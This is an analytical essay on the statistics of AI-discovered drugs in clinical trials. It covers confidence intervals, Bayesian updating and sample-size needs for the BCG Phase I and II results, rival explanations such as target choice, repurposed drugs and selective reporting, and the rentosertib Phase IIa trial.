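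### The Phase I result

Twenty-one successes out of 24 is 87.5%. The usual measure of uncertainty about the true rate, a 95% confidence interval, runs from 68% to 97%. If the true rate were 68%, 21 or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97%, 21 or fewer would be equally rare. This interval is almost three times as wide as the study's published range of "80–90%", which looks like a margin of error but isn't one.

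To compare the result with a baseline, suppose that AI-discovered drugs really have the same chance of passing Phase I as ordinary drugs. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* puts that chance at 52%. The probability of 21 or more successes is then

$$P(X \ge 21) = \sum_{k=21}^{24} \binom{24}{k}\, 0.52^{k}\, 0.48^{24-k}$$

where $\binom{24}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick which $k$ of the 24 drugs succeed. The four terms are about 0.000243, 0.000036, 0.000003 and 0.0000002, and they add up to 0.00028. Ordinary drugs would do this well about once in 3,500 samples of this size.

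A higher baseline makes the result less remarkable:

| Phase I baseline | Where it comes from | Successes expected out of 24 | Chance of 21 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Observed transitions | 12.5 | 0.0003 |
| 66% | Wong and colleagues' reconstructed paths | 15.8 | 0.02 |
| 70% | The FDA's public guide | 16.8 | 0.04 |

The AI-discovered drugs succeeded more often than every baseline in the table, but the strength of the evidence varies about 150-fold depending on the baseline. The 52% figure is probably the fairest of the three, since reconstructed paths tend to overstate success. The result is only borderline against the FDA's 70%, which lies inside the confidence interval.

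The figure of 0.0003 is the probability that a group of drugs with the baseline success rate would do at least this well by luck, not the probability that AI makes no difference. The AI-discovered drugs could have had a better chance of success for reasons unrelated to AI, such as safer targets. The calculation also treats the 24 drugs as independent. Drugs from the same company or aimed at the same protein tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval somewhat understates the uncertainty.

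Niazi regards the Phase I figures as a preliminary signal worth testing. That seems a little too cautious about the numbers themselves, which are hard to explain by chance, but about right about their cause. PitchBook's analysts were less cautious, suggesting in a passage quoted by BioSpace that the higher Phase I rate "may reflect improved target selection". Phase I results are weak evidence for that, because the only kind of target selection that would affect them is the choice of targets that are safe to block.

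### The Phase II result

For 4 successes out of 10, the same method gives an interval from 12% to 74%. That covers every published Phase II baseline, from Wong and colleagues' 27% to their probably mistaken 58%.

One can also ask how well each possible success rate predicts the actual result:

| True Phase II success rate | Chance of exactly 4 successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 29% (each use of each drug) | 19% |
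| 40% (close to the rate per lead use) | 25% |
| 49% (reconstructed paths, corrected) | 22% |
| 58% (reconstructed paths, as published) | 13% |

Dividing 25% by 19% gives 1.3, so someone who thought true success rates of 40% and 29% equally likely before the study should consider 40% about 1.3 times as likely as 29% after it. The result is therefore hardly any evidence for 40% over 29%. It can't rule out a true rate of 58% either, since ten drugs with that rate would have four or fewer successes about 20% of the time.

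A different result for one of the ten drugs could have changed how people read the study. If one of the four successes had failed, the rate would have been 30% and PitchBook would have had no improvement to report. One more success would have made it 50%, and the study might have become known for showing that AI picks better targets.

### "No difference shown" and "shown to be no different"

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same ten drugs. BioSpace, summarizing PitchBook's analysis, wrote that 40% "still tops" the industry average. *Technological and industrial trends in China's pharmaceutical sector* says the rates in both phases beat those of traditional approaches. But the researchers who ran rentosertib's Phase IIa trial wrote in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs "have experienced similar levels of phase 2 trial failure" to other drugs. *Artificial Intelligence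 in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* also says progression rates are similar to those of traditional compounds, though it says it is too early for definitive conclusions.

Ten drugs are too few to demonstrate the difference the first group claims. The second group is closer to the truth, but "similar" is correct only if it means that nobody has shown a difference. Nobody has shown that the two rates are close, which would require an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference worth caring about.

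A sample of ten drugs was unlikely to reveal a moderate improvement. By the usual standard (a two-sided test at the 5% level), at least seven of the ten would have had to succeed for the result to be significantly better than 29%. If AI had really raised the success rate to 40%, seven or more would succeed only about 5% of the time, so the failure to find an improvement of that size is little evidence that there was none.

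This weakens the popular claim that AI has improved molecules but not targets. In Phase I, the AI-discovered drugs did 1.68 times as well as the 52% baseline. If AI had improved Phase II by the same factor, the success rate there would be about 49%, and four or fewer successes out of ten would happen 41% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with AI having helped as much in Phase II as it appears to have helped in Phase I. The popular claim may well be true, and there are good biological reasons to expect it, but those reasons support it much more than the trial results do.

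### How many drugs would be enough

A standard formula gives the number of completed programs needed to tell a true rate $p_1$ from a baseline $p_0$:

$$n = \left( \frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0} \right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard above, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With $p_0 = 0.289$ (the 29% baseline, less rounded) and $p_1 = 0.40$, the top of the fraction is 1.301 and the bottom is 0.111. The fraction equals 11.72, and its square is about 137.

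The number of completed programs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect being looked for. If AI had doubled the Phase II success rate to 58%, roughly 20 programs would be enough to detect it. Showing that AI makes no important difference takes more, because the rate has to be measured precisely. Measuring a rate of about 40% to within ten points either way takes about 92 programs, and measuring it to within five points takes about 369. These numbers treat the baseline success rate as known exactly, which is a generous assumption given how much published baselines differ.

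Only 8 of the 117 drugs on Haque and colleagues' list had completed Phase II by December 2025. Completing a trial doesn't mean the drug succeeded, so this count doesn't change the 40% success rate, but it does show how slowly the evidence is arriving. Even if all 117 drugs completed Phase II, there would be too few to tell a 40% success rate from 29% reliably, and many will stop before then.

The eight programs shouldn't be added to the earlier ten, because the two counts use different definitions and some drugs are probably in both. But even if we generously assume that all eight were new and three succeeded, the combined result would be 7 successes out of 18, or 39%, with an interval from 17% to 64%. That interval would still include both 29% and 58%.

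### Starting from what is already known

A confidence interval for the success rate of ten new drugs leaves out everything known before the study, even though the industry has already tested thousands of drugs. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by starting with a *prior*, which is an estimate of the success rate and a weight for how firmly one holds it, and then updating it with the new results.

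It is convenient to measure the weight in drugs. If the prior estimate is $p_0$ and is worth $m$ drugs, then after $s$ successes in $n$ new drugs the updated estimate is

$$\frac{m\,p_0 + s}{m + n}$$

Suppose someone expects AI-discovered drugs to succeed in Phase II 29% of the time, but holds this view loosely, as if it came from only ten drugs. This is equivalent to having already seen 2.9 successes in 10. Adding 4 successes in 10 gives 6.9 out of 20, or 34.5%, and the range of plausible rates is still wide, from roughly 16% to 56%. If they held the view as firmly as if it came from a hundred drugs, the same results would raise their estimate only to 33 out of 110, or 30%.

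The same two people would change their minds much more about Phase I. Starting from 52%, the first would move to 77% and the second to 59%.

| Prior | Phase I estimate after 21 of 24 | Phase II estimate after 4 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 drugs | 52% → 77% | 29% → 34.5% |
| Worth 100 drugs | 52% → 59% | 29% → 30% |

The right weight for the prior depends on how much AI-discovered drugs resemble ordinary ones. The thousands of programs in the large historical databases don't justify an enormous weight by themselves, because they only show how often ordinary drugs succeed. The more a person thinks AI could change how companies choose targets, the lighter the prior they should use. Either way, they won't learn much from ten drugs. The starting point matters too. Anyone who begins at 39.5%, Hay and colleagues' rate for lead uses, will stay almost exactly there whatever the weight, because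 4 of 10 is 40%.

### The projected doubling of success

Jayatunga and colleagues combined their Phase I and Phase II rates with historical Phase III rates to project *end-to-end success*, the probability that a drug entering Phase I is eventually approved. They projected that it would rise from 5–10% to about 9–18%. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* describes this as a doubling of the drug industry's research productivity. The projection is probably the study's most consequential number, since a doubling would mean twice as many new medicines from the same trials.

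The projection multiplies the success rates of successive phases. With rates of 80–90% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, 32–36% of drugs reach Phase III. For 9–18% to win approval, between 28% and 50% of those must succeed. The low end of that range is close to the FDA guide's rate for Phase III.

A single set of baselines makes it easier to see where the increase comes from. Ordinary drugs pass Phase I 52% of the time and Phase II 28.9% of the time, and about 7.9% of them eventually win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. This implies that about 52.6% of the drugs entering Phase III get approved, because 0.52 × 0.289 × 0.526 = 0.079. Holding that last share fixed gives the following results:

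| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drugs | 52% | 28.9% | 7.9% |
| Study's Phase I rate only | 87.5% | 28.9% | 13.3% |
| Study's rates for both phases | 87.5% | 40% | 18.4% |
| Phase II at the bottom of its interval | 87.5% | 12% | 5.6% |
| Phase II at the top of its interval | 87.5% | 74% | 34% |
| Both phases after updating a prior worth 100 drugs | 59% | 30% | 9.3% |

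The third row is close to the top of the projected range and to the 18% that PitchBook suggested. About half of the increase from 7.9% comes from Phase I, and the other half comes from treating 40% in Phase II as a real improvement on 28.9%. The Phase II half is doubtful. Uncertainty about Phase II alone means that end-to-end success could be anywhere from 5.6%, which is worse than for ordinary drugs, to 34%. If the right Phase II baseline is 39.5%, the end-to-end success rate for ordinary drugs is 10.8% rather than 7.9%, and almost all of the remaining increase comes from Phase I.

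The last row, a reasonable estimate for a skeptic, shows a rise from 7.9% to 9.3%. That would be valuable in an industry that spends so much on failures, but it is far less than a doubling.

Every row also assumes that AI-discovered drugs will do as well in Phase III as other drugs. BCG hopes they will do better, because many companies are now investing in AI to find and validate targets. The study had no Phase III results to test either expectation.

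Counting the Phase I gain as a gain in medicines also assumes that the additional drugs that pass are as likely to work as the rest. Suppose instead that AI companies kept going with drugs that others would have dropped, and that none of these worked. Out of 100 drugs, 87.5 would enter Phase II instead of 52, but the same 15 would succeed there, so the Phase II success rate would fall to about 17%. At that rate, 4 or more successes out of 10 would happen about 8% of the time. The Phase II result is therefore mild evidence against this explanation. With the 39.5% baseline, however, the Phase II rate would fall only to about 23%, and 4 out of 10 would not be surprising.

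## Other explanations for the pattern: target choice, old drugs, company incentives and publicity

AI-discovered drugs usually come from young companies, often act on targets that other companies have already tried, and are sometimes old medicines with new uses. Any of these could affect how the drugs do in trials, regardless of how good the AI was. In the BCG study, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase I rate is 35.5 percentage points above the 52% baseline, while the Phase II rate looks ordinary. A good rival explanation should therefore account for both the higher success rate in Phase I and the ordinary one in Phase II.

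### Targets that other companies have already tried

A company that tests a drug against a familiar protein already knows a good deal about how blocking that protein affects people. The new compound may have side effects of its own, but blocking the target is unlikely to cause unexpected harm. A company that keeps to familiar targets should pass Phase I more often than one that tries new targets, whatever software its chemists use.

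How well a drug against a familiar target does in Phase II depends on why the target is familiar. Zasocitinib's target already had an approved psoriasis drug, so the pill was likely to work in psoriasis patients too. But companies can know a target well without knowing how to treat patients by acting on it. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) counted 54 drugs in development against tau, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, when the only approved tau product was a diagnostic. Drugs against such targets could pass Phase I easily but have no advantage in Phase II.

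Target choice is a confounder only when people chose the target. If an AI system proposed a target that turned out to be safe and effective, that success should count as the AI's. The BCG study included drugs with targets chosen by people and drugs with targets proposed by AI, so part of any effect of target choice could be an effect of AI.

AI companies seem to work mostly on familiar targets. *From Lab to Clinic* maps the pipelines of six of them, including Insilico Medicine, Schrödinger and Relay Therapeutics, and finds the proteins PD-1, PD-L1, EGFR and TYK2 in several of those pipelines. The first three are among the most crowded targets in the industry, with 194, 191 and 208 drugs in development against them by L.E.K.'s count. Scientific Computing World, a trade magazine, reports that most "AI-first" molecules in trials act on established targets. Stańczak and Niazi wrote in 2026 that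 no small molecule designed with generative AI against a truly new "undruggable" cancer target had yet reached the clinic.

However, ordinary companies often work on the same proteins as one another. Koller's essay cites L.E.K. figures showing that about a quarter of the 13,600 drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets. (Some accounts of the essay say 38, probably because L.E.K. later removed one protein from its count.) About 100 new targets entered the pipeline each year before the pandemic, but only 30 did in 2024. These figures cover the whole industry and leave out about 11,000 drugs with no specified target, so they can't show that AI companies are more cautious than their rivals.

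If all drug developers crowd into established targets equally, target choice can't explain why AI-discovered drugs would do better than other drugs of the same age. It could still explain why they do better than older drugs, which is the comparison people make. About nine new targets entered the pipeline for every 1,000 active drug programs in 2015, compared with between one and two in 2024. A baseline of older programs therefore probably contains a larger share of exploratory drugs than a recent group.

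A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that drugs pass Phase I 75% of the time if their target is known and 50% of the time if it is novel. If 80% of the drugs in one group have known targets, its pass rate will be 70%. If only 30% do in another group, its pass rate will be 57.5%. The first group's pass rate is 12.5 points higher, although AI helped neither group. *Standardization* corrects for this by calculating the rates for known and novel targets separately, then averaging them with the same weights for both groups. With equal weights, both groups have a pass rate of 62.5%.

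In general, if $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the shares of known targets in the two groups, and $s_K$ and $s_N$ are the pass rates for known and novel targets, then

$$\text{spurious gap} = (k_A - k_B)(s_K - s_N)$$

In the example, the gap is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points. It can't easily be much bigger, because it is the product of two fractions. With the same difference in target mix, known targets would have to pass 71 points more often than novel ones to account for all 35.5 points, which is not believable.

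Jayatunga and colleagues replied to this objection in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that at least three of the molecules they studied had novel targets and that all three had passed Phase I. That is a fair point, but three drugs are weak evidence. If drugs with novel targets passed Phase I half the time, all three would pass by chance 12.5% of the time.

The reply also suggests that novel targets were rare in the sample. Companies had not disclosed every target, but if only 3 of the 24 were novel, the invented pass rates above would give an expected success rate of 72%. Ordinary drugs would then succeed at least 21 times out of 24 about 6% of the time, compared with 0.03% of the time at the 52% baseline. Target choice could therefore make the Phase I result much less surprising, but whether it does depends on how much safer known targets are in Phase I, which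 the argument doesn't establish.

### Targets with genetic support

Some novel targets are much more likely than others to lead to a successful drug. If people born with an unusual version of a gene tend to get a disease, or to escape it, this serves as a rough natural experiment on the protein that the gene encodes. A drug that acts on the protein then has *genetic support* for that disease.

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a drug's chances improve when genetic evidence links its target to the disease. The study checked 29,476 pairings of a target with a disease, taken from a commercial database of drug programs, against genetic studies of the same or a very similar disease. About 7% had genetic support. Those pairings were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from Phase I to the market, and 3.7 times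 as likely when the evidence came from a catalog of inherited conditions, which usually leave less doubt about which gene is responsible.

The effect of genetic support is large, but it is too small in Phase I to explain the pattern. Minikel and colleagues found that, in most areas of medicine, genetic support helped most in Phases II and III and least in Phase I. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* gives figures by phase for one strong kind of evidence, variants that probably damage the protein itself. Targets with this evidence succeeded 1.20 times as often in Phase I, 1.26 times as often in Phase II and 2.07 times as often in Phase III. Even if every AI-discovered drug had such a target and no ordinary drug did, the expected Phase I success rate would rise only from 52% to about 62%.

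A company that chose its targets well by this standard should instead have more success than others in the later phases. AI-discovered drugs have shown no clear advantage there, though a 1.26-fold advantage could easily go undetected in ten Phase II results.

It is also unclear how much a company gains by deliberately looking for genetic support. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that earlier studies of the same kind were retrospective and did not select programs that genetic data had originally inspired. Minikel and colleagues likewise report that researchers found most of the supporting evidence after the drug programs had begun. Only 4.8% of the pairings then in trials had genetic support, so companies could use much more of it, and they can do so without AI by consulting public databases. An AI system that mostly repeats what those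 databases contain deserves little of the credit for any gain.

### How AstraZeneca improved without AI

Success rates can change greatly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. At AstraZeneca, the share of candidates reaching the end of Phase III rose from 4% to 19% after the company reviewed its failures and introduced the "5R" framework, which checks for the right target, right tissue, right safety, right patient and right commercial potential.

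The increase was nearly fivefold, while the BCG study projected a doubling from AI. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different parts of development. According to Deep Phenotype, AstraZeneca reported that its projects afterwards rarely failed because of safety problems or because nobody could show that the drug affected its target.

The 5R result also has weaknesses. AstraZeneca compared itself with its own past, without a control group, and started from a low 4%. A company will often recover somewhat after a few very bad years even if it changes nothing. Stricter checks may also have discouraged teams from nominating risky drugs, which would raise the success rate without producing more medicines. Much the same objections apply to the AI figures, and anyone who accepts AstraZeneca's improvement at face value should be equally willing to accept that good management could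 produce the AI companies' results.

An older example matches the supposed AI pattern even more closely. In 1991, about 40% of drug failures happened because the body absorbed the compound badly or cleared it too fast. By 2000 the figure was about 10%, after companies began screening for these problems in early laboratory tests. Efficacy did not improve over the same period. So the industry got better at making molecules, but not at choosing targets, well before the first AI-designed drug entered a trial.

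Most AI companies are young enough to have learned from all this before they chose their first drug. When analysts compare them with a baseline that includes older programs, some of the gains from what the industry learned will look like a benefit of AI.

### Old drugs and bought-in drugs

Repurposed drugs have an advantage in Phase I because doctors have already given them to many people. A safety trial should go well unless the new use needs a much higher dose or involves frailer patients. They have no such advantage in Phase II, because nobody has tested whether they work against the new disease. Repurposing would therefore produce almost exactly the observed pattern.

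How much of the Phase I gap the inclusion of old drugs explains depends on how many of the 24 drugs were old. Old drugs had fallen to about 15% of the AI pipeline by 2023, but the drugs that had finished Phase I by then had mostly started early, when old drugs dominated. Old drugs could therefore have made up well over 15% of the 24.

Assume that repurposed drugs always pass Phase I and that the others pass 52% of the time:

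| Old drugs among the 24 | Expected Phase I rate | Chance of 21 or more successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.03% |
| 4 (about 15%) | 60% | 0.2% |
| 12 (half) | 76% | 9% |
| 18 (three quarters) | 88% | 69% |

The result would still be very surprising if four of the drugs were old, but only mildly surprising if 12 were, because the 12 new drugs would then need only nine successes. Repurposing could explain the whole gap only if about three quarters of the sample were old drugs, which seems unlikely.

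Two things make the effect smaller than the table suggests. A company with good safety data can often skip Phase I and start in Phase II, in which case the drug never enters the Phase I count. The baseline also includes old drugs, because it counts every new use that a company tests. The effect therefore depends on how many more old drugs the AI group contains than the baseline does.

Bought-in drugs cause a similar problem. Some AI companies have a discovery platform but no drug in trials, which makes it hard to impress investors, so they buy a candidate that someone else has developed. DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告* (2026), a Chinese profile of Koller's work, summarizes an interview in which she described this practice. She said her own company, insitro, had refused to do it because even a successful bought-in drug would not show that the platform works. A survey that counts drugs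 by company could still credit such a drug to AI. The seller has usually done the early safety work, so these drugs too should do well in Phase I.

### More cancer drugs

Cancer drugs make up about half of the trials in the BCG study but 37% of the general baseline, which puts AI companies at a disadvantage in both Phase I and Phase II. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that cancer drugs in 2017–2025 had failure rates of 64.7% in Phase I, 79.2% in Phase II and 43.7% in Phase III. The review's wording is confusing, but these must be failure rates, because the corresponding success rates multiply to the 4.1% overall success rate it gives for cancer drugs.

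If cancer drugs pass Phase I 35% of the time and all drugs together pass 52% of the time, the others must pass about 62% of the time. A group that is half cancer drugs should then pass about 49% of the time. Adjusting for disease therefore lowers the Phase I baseline by about three points and makes the AI result slightly more impressive. The size of the adjustment is rough because the two sources cover different years and count programs differently, but it is fairly safe to say that the baseline should be lower.

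### Failures that take longer to appear

When Jayatunga and colleagues counted results in December 2023, most of the 75 drugs had none. Statisticians call it *censoring* when a count stops before every outcome is known. Leaving out the unfinished trials biases the success rate only if successes tend to take more or less time to appear than failures.

When a drug succeeds in Phase I, the company soon starts a Phase II trial and has good reason to announce it, but it may leave a disappointing drug listed on its website for a year or two while managers look for a partner or more money. A failure can also become known sooner than a success, since a serious side effect can stop a trial within days. But the Phase I failures in the BCG study were often business decisions, which are easy to postpone.

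Fast growth makes any such delay more important. The number of AI-discovered drugs was growing by about 60% a year. If failures take a year longer than successes to appear, the failures on record come from an earlier and smaller group of drugs. For a true success rate $p$, yearly growth by a factor $g$ and an extra delay of $d$ years for failures,

$$\text{apparent rate} = \frac{p\,g^{d}}{p\,g^{d} + (1-p)}$$

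With $p = 0.52$ and $g = 1.6$, a delay of one year gives an apparent rate of 63%, and a delay of two years gives 73%. Reaching 87.5% would take a delay of about four years. If the field were not growing, there would be no bias in the long run, because the successes and failures would come from groups of the same size.

The same delay would inflate the Phase II success rate. If Phase II failures also took an extra year, an apparent rate of 40% would correspond to a true rate of about 29%, which is the industry average per drug use.

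### Companies with only one drug

Unlike a large company, which can move its staff to another project, a small company that drops its only drug may have to close. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to find the Phase I results encouraging and continue, even when an outsider would stop.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Companies that had not yet brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much worse and fewer of their drugs went on to Phase III. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers of single-drug companies were reluctant to give up their only drug, while companies with several drugs found it easier to drop weak ones.

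In the AI figures, success in Phase I often just means that the company chose to move the drug to Phase II. If the company's standard for that decision is low, its Phase I success rate rises, but the weaker drugs it lets through later lower its Phase II rate.

The weaker drugs need not all fail. Let $a$ be the number of drugs that a strict company would advance and $s$ their success rate in Phase II. A lenient company also advances $x$ weaker drugs, which succeed at a lower rate $w$. Its Phase II rate is

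$$\frac{a\,s + x\,w}{a + x}$$

Out of 100 ordinary drugs, a strict company advances 52 from Phase I to Phase II, where 29% of them succeed. A hypothetical lenient company starts with identical drugs but also advances half of the 48 that the strict company drops, and these are half as likely to work. Its Phase I success rate is higher, at 76%, and its Phase II rate is lower, at 24%, only because it advances more drugs.

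Leniency can still be reasonable. In this example, the lenient company ends up with between 18 and 19 Phase II successes instead of 15, but it has to run 24 more trials and ask many more patients to take drugs that don't work.

If AI companies are lenient in Phase I, the 4 successes out of 10 in Phase II may look ordinary only because weak drugs hid a real improvement in the rest. But ten drugs with an expected success rate of 24% would still produce four or more successes about a fifth of the time, so the data can't settle this either. Multiplying the success rates for the two phases provides a partial check, because the result depends much less on how strict companies are in Phase I. The combined rate is 35% for AI-discovered drugs and 15% for the baseline, but the uncertainty in Phase II alone puts the first figure anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

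It is unclear how well the finding from the 1990s applies to AI companies. Many of them are small and unprofitable, and half of their trials are in cancer, as in Guedj and Scharfstein's sample. But an AI company can tell investors that its platform will soon produce another drug, which should make the first one easier to drop. Business decisions caused many of the Phase I failures in the BCG study, so some AI companies do drop drugs early.

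### What companies announce

Most people hear about a trial from the company that ran it, and companies have a reason to publicize good results. They may say nothing about a bad one and remove the drug from the list on their website. Niazi writes that failures are also "markedly underreported" when researchers test AI predictions in new experiments.

If companies report all their successes but only a fraction $b$ of their failures become known, a true success rate of $p$ will appear to be $p / (p + (1-p)\,b)$. Hiding a third of the failures would make 52% look like 62%, and hiding half would make it look like 68%. To make it look like 87.5%, companies would have to hide about 85% of their failures.

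That much concealment is hard to reconcile with the BCG study's own numbers. If the true success rate were 52%, 21 successes should come with about 19 failures. The study recorded three, so about 16 would be missing. But 67 of the study's 75 molecules were still in trials in 2023, so only eight had stopped altogether. The missing failures would have to be drugs that companies had given up on but still listed as active, or drugs that had disappeared before anyone compiled the list. Some of both probably exist, but 16 would be a lot.

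Companies also have some choice over what to call a success. A company can announce that a drug was "safe and well tolerated" in a Phase I trial, which is an achievable goal, even if the drug's level in the blood was too low to be useful. The conflicting accounts of DSP-1181 reflect this ambiguity.

In Phase II the usual method is to emphasize whichever measurement went well. A trial might record ten different outcomes, such as symptoms, scans and blood markers. If the drug does nothing and each outcome has an independent 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one will look good is

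$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

In practice the outcomes tend to move together, which lowers the figure. But a company that can choose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results still has a decent chance of announcing a success with a drug that doesn't work. Registering one main outcome in advance prevents this if readers check the announcement against the registration.

Selective announcements and lenient decisions about which drugs to advance both raise the Phase I success rate. Selective announcements also raise the Phase II rate, but lenient decisions lower it, so together they could make the Phase II rate look normal.

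Selective reporting affects ordinary drugs too, and the large commercial databases behind the baselines rely partly on what companies disclose. The bias is worse for AI only if AI companies are more selective than others. They may be, because many sell investors a platform as well as a drug, so each result affects the value of everything else they plan to make. Shaywitz and his co-authors looked for evidence of clinical benefit from AI, rather than announcements of it, and called what they found "disappointingly limited".

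### How much each explanation could account for

The table ranks the explanations by how far each could move the Phase I rate from the 52% baseline. The cases are illustrative because nobody has published the data needed to measure them.

| Explanation | Illustrative case | Change in Phase I rate | Effect on Phase II rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient decisions | Companies keep half of the drugs that others drop | +24 points | Lowers it |
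| Old and bought-in drugs | They make up 15% to 50% of the group | +7 to +24 | Little |
| Failures that appear late | A delay of one to two years | +11 to +21 | Raises it |
| Known targets | 80% of targets are known, against 30% | +12.5 | Raises it if the target is proven in that disease |
| Unreported failures | A third stay hidden | +10 | Raises it |
| Genetic support | Half of targets have it, against 5% | About +5 | Raises it |
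| More cancer drugs | Half of the group, against 37% | −3 | Lowers it slightly |

Lenient decisions rank first because they could explain a large part of the gap, fit the pattern in both phases, and have support from a study of similar companies. Old drugs are a close second. The sample certainly included some, and anyone with the full list could easily count them. Late and unreported failures overlap because a quietly abandoned drug looks the same as one whose trial is still going, so their effects shouldn't simply be added.

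No single explanation accounts for the whole gap without extreme assumptions, but several modest ones together come close. The expected success rate is 49% after allowing for the extra cancer drugs, and adding 12 points for known targets raises it to 61%. If failures appear a year late, the apparent rate rises to about 72%. If 4 of the 24 drugs were also old ones that were certain to pass, the expected rate for the group is about 76%, and 21 or more would succeed about 14% of the time. This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing and doesn't require any company to have been lenient or hidden a failure.

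This calculation doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. If AI really had improved the molecules, 21 out of 24 would be at least as likely, and the BCG figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

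## What individual trials confirmed and refuted

Pooled success rates combine drugs for which AI did very different jobs. In a trial of a single drug, outsiders usually know what the AI contributed, so the result can count for or against a particular claim. But a drug can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI's claim, and it can look good in a small trial even if the claim is wrong.

A failed trial is stronger evidence against a target when researchers have ruled out other explanations for the failure. In the earlier example of a drug with a 50% chance of having the right target, a Phase II failure lowers that chance to 26%. If tests also show that the compound acted on its target, the chance falls to 17%, because a bad compound can no longer explain the failure. If the trial was also large and long enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a benefit, the chance that the target is right falls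 to 5%.

Side effects are weaker evidence about a target, since the compound may have caused them by acting on something else. When a company drops a drug without publishing its data, outsiders learn little more than that the company no longer thought the drug worth funding.

### Rentosertib's target and molecule

Rentosertib is the best test so far of an AI system that proposed both the target and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs for no known reason. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Two older drugs, pirfenidone and nintedanib, slow the disease but don't stop it.

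Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its software proposed the enzyme TNIK as a target after combining measurements of scarred tissue with maps of how proteins interact, published papers, patents and a score for relevance to aging. TNIK ranked first in a search that covered kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs can often block.

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* acknowledges that researchers had long studied TNIK as a cancer target, and the protein takes part in signaling pathways that biologists already associated with scarring. The proposal that blocking it would treat IPF was new. That is still a real target claim, and a riskier one than most AI companies have made, because no one had tested a TNIK blocker in patients with any disease.

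A second program generated molecules to fit the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, they had to form hydrogen bonds with a particular part of TNIK and fill a deep pocket in it. Chemists then made and tested the candidates, with help from a crystal structure of the enzyme. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to the chosen compound. A Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers raised no serious safety concerns.

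### Twelve weeks of treatment

The first trial in patients was a Phase IIa study at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned 71 people with IPF to a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. About half of the patients also took nintedanib or pirfenidone. The primary endpoint was safety. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the most air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

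| Group | Patients | Mean change in FVC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | 10.9 to 185.9 mL |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to 75.6 mL |

The other two groups, also of 18 patients each, took 30 mg once or twice a day.

Any gain in FVC is striking in a disease where the older drugs only slow the loss. But 98.4 mL is the change from the patients' own starting point. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a 2026 review, wrongly presents it as a statistically significant improvement over placebo. The difference from placebo is 98.4 + 20.3 = 118.7 mL, and a rough interval for it comes from combining the margins of error of the two groups:

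$$118.7 \pm \sqrt{87.5^2 + 95.9^2} \approx 118.7 \pm 130$$

The interval runs from about −11 to 249 mL, so it just includes zero. A model that adjusts for patients' starting values could give a somewhat narrower interval. The trial tested three doses, and if rentosertib had no effect, the best of the three would still beat placebo by this much about 9% of the time. The result is suggestive, and the company's report that higher doses tended to do better strengthens it slightly.

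The published loss on placebo is 20.3 mL, but at least one online tracker lists it as 62.3 mL, which would make the drug look considerably better.

Methodologists worry about the dropouts, with good reason in a trial this small. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that only 12 of the 18 patients on the top dose finished the course, compared with 88% of the placebo group. In one analysis, Insilico filled in the missing measurements by assuming that patients who left would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed. If the 12 who finished gained 98.4 mL on average but the six who left lost an average of 100 mL, the average gain for the whole group would be only 32 mL. Nothing in particular suggests that this happened, and liver trouble, a common reason for leaving, may be unrelated to the lungs.

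FVC is also a noisy measurement because it depends on how hard the patient blows. Two patients, one of them on placebo, had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. In a group of 17, a 600 mL error in one person's starting value moves the average by about 35 mL. Insilico rightly repeated its analysis without these two patients.

The trial met its safety goal, since side effects were about as common with rentosertib as with placebo. But seven patients, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction. The studies in healthy volunteers had shown no sign of this. Patients with IPF would need to take the drug for years, often together with nintedanib, so the molecule claim also remains unresolved.

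Blood tests gave some support to the claim about the drug's target. COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, fell most in the top-dose group and fell further in patients whose FVC improved more. When researchers measure thousands of proteins, some will track FVC by chance, but a lung specialist might have picked COL1A1 in advance.

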